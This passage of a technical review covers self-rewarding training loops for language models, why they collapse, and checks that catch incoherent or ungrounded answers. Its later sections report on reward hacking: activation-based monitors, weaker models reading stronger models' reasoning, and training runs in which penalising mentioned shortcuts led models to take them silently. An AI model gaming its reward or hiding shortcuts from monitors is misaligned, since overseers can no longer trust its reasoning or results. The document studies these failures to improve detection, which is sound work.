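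They attribute the decline to overconfidence. Words such as "but", "wait" and "because" often come at points where the model is uncertain what to write next, so a reward for certainty discourages them. The frequency of these words in Qwen2.5-3B's answers fell from 0.7% to 0.3% in 40 steps. With fewer of them, the model may be less likely to check its first idea. The evidence is a correlation, however, and in Qwen3-4B the frequency hardly changed after step 20.

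Models already trained to follow instructions gained little from self-rewards. Zhang and colleagues tested this by blending the weights of a base model with those of its instruction-trained version. Only the blends that started with high entropy improved noticeably. Qwen2.5-Math, which had been trained on a lot of mathematics, kept improving throughout training.

### What collapsed text looks like

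Majority-vote rewards can cause a more severe failure. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used them to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of about 17,400 hard mathematics problems. Accuracy on other tests at first rose as fast as with true labels, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed as the reward suddenly jumped.

By step 1,200, the model gave the answer 1 to every question. Asked how many perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5, it wrote "espionage—" and a boxed 1. Another response was "drained", a boxed 1 and "Zac MemoryStream". The random words did not lower the agreement reward. Giving the same answer to everything guarantees full agreement and is easier than solving hard problems.

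The same reward can also leave the text readable. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows two responses from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of training on science questions. In one, the model correctly calculates that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gives 0 as its final answer. In the other, it derives the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answers 0. Both responses got a full reward. Unlike the DAPO responses, which are incoherent by the definitions used here, these are fluent but end in an ungrounded answer.

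Collapse under confidence rewards has different symptoms. In some of Zhang and colleagues' runs, responses suddenly became far shorter. A confidence reward should also favour repetition and give low scores to random words like those in the DAPO responses.

Training on a small test set is less likely to make the model give the same answer to every problem. Shafayat and colleagues saw no fall in accuracy when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model came to answer nearly every problem consistently, but its answers differed between problems. They suggest that with so few problems, the samples soon agree on each one and the updates stop. With a large set, new disagreements keep arising, and giving the same answer to every problem would resolve them. He and colleagues also found that small datasets prevent collapse, and they describe test-time training as a safe application. It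 is safe from this kind of collapse, but Lin and colleagues' results show that the model can still settle on wrong answers to individual problems.

### Why training on wrong votes can still help

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* offers the best defence of majority rewards. Each update combines the contributions of many questions, so wrong labels do serious harm only if they push the weights in a common direction. Suppose 64 of the 256 questions in an update have wrong labels, and each of those 64 moves the weights by one unit. Together they move the weights 64 units if they all push in the same direction, but only about $\sqrt{64}$, or 8 units, if their directions are unrelated, because most of the movement cancels out.

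To test this, the researchers compared updates based on votes with updates based on the answer key, using five models from the Qwen and Llama families. They estimated the cosine between the two average update directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The estimates for all five models were between 0.997 and 1.013, within the margin of error of 1. The errors in the votes were about as unrelated to one another as random rewards would be.

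They then deliberately reversed some of the true rewards. Reversing 20% at random left the cosine at 1. It fell to 0.29 when they reversed the same share by a single rule that favoured short wrong responses over long right ones. With 31% reversed by that rule, the update pointed slightly away from the right direction. This also helps explain why confidence is a worse training signal than votes. A confidence reward favours the same kind of response on every question, and the cosine for one such reward was 0.90.

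So training can correct the model's answer to the baker question even though that question's label is wrong. In the first update of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, and the combined update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them. The effect carried over to the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, which the model was not training on. At the start, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of these. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Only about 3 of the other 68 went from right to wrong.

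These results look much better than Lin and colleagues' count of damaged problems, but the two studies are compatible. Lin and colleagues found little damage in Qwen3-4B too, and most of the damage they counted was in a weaker Llama model. They also trained repeatedly on the same small test sets, while *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* used a large and varied collection of questions. The paper warns that errors may accumulate when training returns to the same questions.

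Training on majority votes still improves accuracy less than training on true labels. After 20 steps, the accuracy of single answers on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with true labels. But the accuracy of a majority vote of 64 answers rose only from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes, compared with 84.5% with true labels. Training on votes mainly made the model give its existing majority answer more often, while training on true labels also changed the majority answer itself. The training runs used only one Qwen model, and Qwen models are known to improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so other models may benefit less.

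The method works best when the model already knows the subject. When Zuo and colleagues grouped problems by difficulty, the gain shrank from 45 points on the easiest to 17 on the hardest. Shafayat and colleagues found that training on only the easiest third of the DAPO dataset prevented collapse for as long as they continued training. They could identify those problems without an answer key by measuring how strongly the model's samples agreed. Stopping early also preserved most of the improvement, and labels for 1% of the problems were enough to decide when to stop.

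Researchers disagree about whether the labels should change during training. Shafayat and colleagues found that training on fixed labels from the original model prevented collapse and reached accuracy similar to training on changing labels. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, fixed labels were almost as accurate as current ones but produced much less of the update that the correct answers would have. Fixed labels stop a growing error from feeding back into the vote, but they also can't improve as the model does.

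## Which checks reveal incoherent or ungrounded output?

Shafayat and colleagues trained a model whose self-reward jumped when it began to answer 1 to every question. Detecting such a failure requires a measurement that the loop is not optimising. A check can examine the text, its link to the question, the hidden states, the judge or the loop's progress, but each kind of check misses some failures.

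### Reading the text alone

Measuring an output's likelihood under a second language model is a test for incoherence that takes little compute. The program gives that model the question and the answer and records the probability of each token in the answer. The test uses a second model because the loop may already have raised the probabilities that the first model assigns to its output.

It is better to score short stretches of an answer than the whole answer, because an overall average can hide a short broken opening. If ordinary tokens have a log-probability of −0.3 and tokens in broken text have −5, a 150-token answer that opens with 8 broken tokens averages −0.55. An ordinary answer full of unusual names might also reach that average, but the worst ten-token stretch in the broken answer averages about −4.1.

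Likelihood does not catch repetition, because repeated phrases are highly predictable. Repetition can be measured directly with a rate such as the share of four-word sequences that have already appeared in the same answer. This rate catches text that loops, but it misses LatentSeek's "Let find this, let'll more understand it", which never repeats four words in a row. Restating the question or listing similar calculations also raises the rate, so it is fairer to compare it with the rate for plain CoT answers to the same questions.

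People or a language model can also rate readability directly. They should take a random sample of outputs and mark each sentence as readable or not, without knowing whether the final answer is right. The examples Li and colleagues printed were not a random sample.

All three text checks miss fluent errors. They would also pass the empty reply to the baker, which begins "I have considered this carefully".

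### Comparing the answer with the question

Next, a program extracts and redoes each calculation in the answer, then traces every number back to the question or to an earlier result. Here is how this works on the invented answers to the baker question, which had 3 trays of 4 rolls and 5 rolls sold.

| Answer | Readability | Recomputed arithmetic | Source of each number |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let tray, of rollsThe 12 down sell 5 andSo left: 7" | Fails | Nothing to recompute | 12 has no stated source |
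| "The baker has 9 rolls and sells 2, which leaves 7." | Passes | Passes | Fails, because 9 and 2 are invented |
| "Three trays of four make 12 rolls. The 5 sold bring it to 17." | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| "I have considered this carefully …" | Passes | Nothing to recompute | No numbers |

The answer 17 passes every check because the mistake is in the interpretation of "sells". Recomputing also tests only the printed argument, which may differ from the reasoning the model used. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) examines this difference.

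Changing a number in the question can reveal that a model has misread it. Suppose a baker has 12 rolls and sells 5, leaving 7. If the baker sells 6 instead, the right answer falls to 6, but a model that adds the rolls sold will go from 17 to 18. An answer that doesn't change is also suspicious, unless the number was irrelevant. Whoever runs the test needs to know which way the answer should move, but not the answer itself. However, the program has to repeat the whole optimisation for the new question, and the answer may change for unrelated reasons. Rerunning the original question with slightly different wording shows how much of this variation to expect.

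GSM-Symbolic, an existing set of altered questions, contains 5,000 variants of GSM8K-style problems generated from templates. Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, report that Llama-3-8B solved 78.4% of GSM8K but 73.6% of the variants, and that Mistral-7B fell from 36.8% to 27.8%. Some of the original answers may have depended on familiar wording or numbers, but the variants may also just be harder. Comparing each question with its own variant would be more informative than comparing the two averages.

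To detect empty text, the program can compare how likely the answer is after the real question and after an unrelated one. "Three trays of four make 12 rolls" is far more likely after the baker question than after one about trains, while the empty reply is about equally likely after both. This test also misses the answer 17, because that answer is clearly about the baker.

### Rebuilding the question from hidden vectors

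ReLAT, the method with which Yuan and colleagues reconstruct the question from 16 internal vectors, turns this link into a number. If $\mathcal{E}$ stands for the vectors and $q_1, q_2, \dots$ for the question's tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k \log P(q_k \mid \mathcal{E}, q_{<k})$$

A low loss means the question is easy to recover. The model predicts each token with the earlier words of the question as input, so many tokens are easy to predict from grammar alone. In the baker question, the tokens that matter are 3, 4, 5 and "sells". A vector could lose all four and still score well on the rest, so a check based on this loss should score the numbers and key words separately.

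A bigger problem with using the loss as a check is that it could fall even if the vectors contain little. ReLAT lowers the loss with 16 updates to a small add-on to the weights, which affects both how the model produces the vectors and how it reconstructs the question from them. The add-on could therefore lower the loss by memorising the question. Giving vectors from a different question to the adapted model would test this. If it still rebuilds the original question, the information is in the weights. Yuan and colleagues don't report this control.

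The ReLAT paper reports a test in which the add-on learns to reconstruct the question without using any vectors. With Qwen3-8B, this version scored 40.4% on GPQA-Diamond, barely above the unadapted model's 39.9%, while ReLAT scored 48.0%. So sending the reconstruction through the vectors seems to help the model answer. But in the published algorithm, the adapted model writes its final answer from the question alone, so the answer does not directly use the vectors that the loss evaluates.

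Yuan and colleagues use reconstruction to improve answers and do not measure how well the loss separates right answers from wrong ones. They call reconstruction a structural check, not a certificate of correctness. It would also produce false alarms in LatentSeek, LTPO and GradCuit. In those methods the model can still read the question while it writes, so an adjusted vector that contains nothing about the question's subject may do no harm.

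In a simpler version for text, a second model is given only the solution, not the question, and writes the question that the solution seems to answer. Given "The baker has 9 rolls and sells 2", it should write a question about 9 rolls, which doesn't match the original question.

### Predicting correctness from hidden states

Du and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from hidden states whether an answer is right. They mainly studied Huginn-3.5B, a model that passes its hidden states through the same block of layers many times, 32 by default, before producing text. For most datasets, they sampled five answers to each training question, labelled them right or wrong, and trained the classifier, a small two-layer network, on the sequences of states. The method needs labels only during training.

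The table compares the classifier's accuracy with that of a constant guess, which labels every answer right or labels every answer wrong, whichever is correct more often. ROC-AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random right answer a higher score than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. CommonsenseQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and MBPP contains short programming tasks.

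| Test set | Constant guess | Classifier | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 52% | 96% | 0.99 |
| GSM8K | 67% | 82% | 0.88 |
| MBPP | 72% | 79% | 0.81 |
| CommonsenseQA | 50% | 62% | 0.67 |

Accuracy alone can be misleading when most of the answers being checked are wrong. One classifier predicted whether OLMo-7B's GSM8K answers were correct and was right 89.6% of the time. But OLMo-7B solved only 12.4% of the questions, so calling every answer wrong would have scored 87.6%. The classifier's ROC-AUC of 0.85 is better evidence that it learned to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

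A classifier can get a high ROC-AUC by recognising hard questions, even if it can't compare two attempts at the same question. When Du and colleagues sampled repeated answers to 1,000 SVAMP problems, Huginn got 486 right every time, 454 wrong every time, and 60 right only some of the time. Choosing answers with the classifier's help gave 53.9% accuracy, or 539 problems. Since 486 of these would be right whatever the classifier chose, about 53 of the 60 mixed problems were answered correctly with its help, compared with about 25 by majority vote. So this classifier can tell right from wrong attempts at the same question, at least on simple arithmetic.

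Checks that used no labels did much worse than the trained classifier. On GSM8K, Huginn solved 32.6% of problems with one answer, and using the classifier to choose among 20 answers raised this to 38.5%. Choosing with two label-free scores computed from the hidden states gave 33.0% and 32.4%, and choosing by the model's own verdict lowered accuracy to 26.2%.

The classifier also transferred to some extent. GSM-Symbolic has no training questions, so Du and colleagues used the classifier trained on GSM8K, and accuracy rose from 26.5% to 30.5%. A classifier trained on CommonsenseQA also helped with mathematics, though the researchers caution that they have not achieved full transfer across all tasks.

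Du and colleagues tested only ordinary samples, so it is unknown whether these results carry over to states optimised by gradient. LatentSeek's edits may produce states unlike any in the classifier's training data. The edits also affect the opening of the answer, which was the least informative part in these tests. On GSM8K, a classifier that used only the first ten tokens' states had a ROC-AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.86 for the last ten.

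Du and colleagues warn that always choosing the highest-scoring candidate can exploit the classifier's errors. Instead, they draw candidates at random and accept each with probability $e^{(r-r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r$ is the candidate's score and $r_{\max}$ is the best score in the group. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a candidate that scores 0.1 below the best has a 37% chance of being accepted each time the program draws it.

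They also prove that accuracy with the classifier is within $\sqrt{4\epsilon/\beta}$ of the accuracy with a perfect one, where $\epsilon$ bounds the classifier's error on every candidate. But if the classifier puts even one answer on the wrong side of 50%, $\epsilon$ is at least 0.5. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the bound is then at least about 4.5, which is uninformative because two accuracies can't differ by more than 1. The empirical results support the method better than this guarantee does.

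### Similar states and live monitors

Another idea is to look for outputs whose hidden states have become unusually alike. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on scores from a reward model. In the deeper layers, pairs of responses with the same human preference label had more similar states than pairs with different labels. Pairs with more similar states also tended to have closer reward scores.

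This makes it plausible that a model that has settled on one way of getting high scores from its judge would produce similar states on every question. Huang and colleagues also observed that responses to the same prompt became more alike late in training. However, the analysis does not test whether similarity can detect over-optimised outputs, and a link with reward scores isn't enough to show that it can. If the reward model overrates a certain style, similar states may just reflect that mistake. A model that has learned to solve a type of problem reliably might also produce similar states.

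Monitors can also read the activations while a model writes. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, looked for reward hacking, which means raising a score in ways its designers did not intend. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. For each monitored layer, they then built a detector in two stages:

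- A sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a small number of active features, processed the activations at each token.
- A linear classifier estimated from those features how likely the activations were to come from the hacking copy.

The monitor averages these estimates over tokens and layers and raises an alarm when the average exceeds 0.5. Its labels are the identities of the two copies, not judgments of individual answers.

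Wilhelm and colleagues tested the monitor on copies of the model that were left out of the monitor's training. These copies had been trained on data with 5% to 90% hacking examples. They compared the monitor's alarms with GPT-4o's judgments of the answers. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hacks that the monitor detects, and a perfect score is 1.

| Hacking examples in the training data | Falcon3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
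|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

The transfer to new mixtures is encouraging, but all of them came from the same two sources of training data, so the monitor may partly recognise the style of those sources. F1 also doesn't show how many of the errors are false alarms, and GPT-4o's judgments are only a proxy.

Llama's scores were highest early in its written reasoning, while Qwen's rose towards the end, so a monitor that checked only the opening could miss hacking in Qwen.

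This monitor wouldn't be expected to flag ungrounded text such as the answer 17, because misreading "sells" isn't an attempt to exploit the judge. LatentSeek edits states after the last layer, so a monitor in an earlier layer can detect only the effects of those edits, once the model processes the new opening.

### Auditing the judge

Researchers can test the judge, rather than inspect the model's output, by giving it answers that it should reject. Blank and generic answers test for the weakness that Zhao and colleagues found, and deliberately wrong answers test whether the judge can spot a mistake. The wrong answers should include correct solutions with one number changed and the model's own errors. The test should also include correct answers, because otherwise a judge that rejects everything would get a perfect score.

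The results need separate rows. In this invented audit, the judge wrongly approves 40 of 200 bad answers, or 20%.

| Submitted answer | Number | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Blank or only punctuation | 50 | 0 |
| Generic text | 50 | 2 |
| Right solution with one number changed | 50 | 8 |
| The model's own wrong answer | 50 | 30 |

The 20% is close to meaningless because it depends on the mix of answers tested. If the researchers added another 200 blank answers and the judge rejected them all, it would fall to 10%. The loop mostly produces answers like those in the last row, where the judge approves 60%. Small samples also leave the true rate uncertain, since no approvals in 50 attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 6%.

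A different judge can then grade the same answers, and it need not be stronger than the model it checks. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had GPT-4o look for reward hacking by reading the reasoning of OpenAI's more capable o3-mini in coding tasks. GPT-4o was an effective monitor, and reading the reasoning could be far more effective than checking only the actions and outputs. GradCuit's judge sees only the final answer, so it may be missing useful information.

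A person can examine the answers on which two judge models disagree. Agreement is less informative, because Zhou found that judges from different companies approve many of the same wrong answers. The audit should also include answers from late in the loop, since a judge that evaluates ordinary text well may fail on incoherent text.

### An audit of 100 questions

The most direct way to check a model that rewards itself is to run it on questions with known answers and record both its self-reward and its true accuracy after every update. Comparing the two shows whether a rising reward still means better answers. The model must not see the answer key, because it could then grade its own answers perfectly.

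In a hypothetical loop that works like LatentSeek, the judge gives 0 to answers it approves and −1 to those it rejects, and the program revises only the rejected ones. The model starts with 60 right answers out of 100. The judge approves 30 of the 60 right answers and 20 of the 40 wrong ones. Since it approves half of each group, its verdicts don't indicate which answers are right.

The program revises the other 50, of which 30 were right. Only 16 of the revised answers are right, because the broken openings make the continuations worse. The judge again approves half, and the loop continues.

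| | Start | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average self-reward | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.12 | −0.06 |
| Right answers | 60 | 46 | 42 | 41 |
| Wrong answers approved so far | 20 | 37 | 48 | 53 |
| Unreadable answers | 0 | 30 | 33 | 33 |
| Answers with faulty arithmetic | 10 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| Answers that fail the changed-number test | 22 | 36 | 40 | 41 |

The self-reward improves at every update while 19 right answers disappear. Anyone watching only the reward would conclude that the method works very well.

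Before any update, the judge audit shows that the judge approves right and wrong answers equally often, so its approval can't guide the search. Accuracy doesn't fall until update 1. With only 100 questions, it helps to compare each question's result before and after the update. If 18 answers went from right to wrong and 4 went from wrong to right, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 0.4% of the time.

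Both of these checks need labels. Of the checks that don't, readability and the changed-number test give a warning at update 1. But thirty unreadable answers would trigger the same readability warning in a run where accuracy was rising, as in LatentSeek's printed examples. The changed-number test measures the fault more directly because it checks whether the answer depends on the question in the right way. Recomputing the arithmetic detects little of the decline because most of the new errors in this example are misreadings.

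The equivalent check for LTPO is to have the model answer from each of the 20 probes and compare the rewards of right and wrong answers to the same question. Checking 100 questions requires 2,000 answers, which takes a lot of compute but is necessary only once for each model and type of question.

### Why a check can stop working once it joins the reward

If a successful check is added to the reward, optimisation can satisfy the check without removing the fault. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accidental case at Google. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts became less common, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

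Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run that did not contribute to any production model. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

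Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, from 100 to 126. About 11 of the first 100 would be silent, compared with about 46 of the later 126. Someone who only counted suspicious words would report a 61% improvement.

Penalising a model for mentioning a shortcut can train it to take the shortcut silently, even if it has no intention to deceive. Suppose an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.6, a shortcut earns 1, and mentioning the shortcut reduces the reward by 0.5. The model then earns 0.5 for a shortcut it mentions, 0.6 for working honestly, and 1 for a shortcut it doesn't mention, so a policy gradient favours the silent shortcut.

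thezvi, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, turns this into a rule that developers should never train on the signal they use to find misbehaviour. For the methods here, the rule is probably too strict. A likelihood term like the one in ∇-Reasoner can keep text readable, and it would be odd to reject that benefit just to preserve likelihood as an alarm. But once the term is in the objective, a high likelihood under the same model is no longer independent evidence of good text. ReLAT's reconstruction loss has the same limitation after ReLAT has spent 16 updates lowering it.

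Repeatedly filtering answers with a check has a similar effect, even without gradients. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are faulty and a check catches 90% of the faults without rejecting any good answers. If the program keeps drawing new, independent answers until one passes, only about 6% of the final answers are faulty. That is a large improvement, but the same check can't detect the remaining faults, because they are all of a kind it misses.

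Finding the incoherent or ungrounded outputs that a loop's own checks miss requires a second check that plays no part in the reward, the filtering or the stopping rule. For a loop that already filters for readability and correct arithmetic, the changed-number test and a labelled sample would be sensible choices. The labelled sample can also become unreliable if researchers keep adjusting the learning rate and threshold until accuracy on it looks good, so the final measurement needs questions that nobody has used for tuning.
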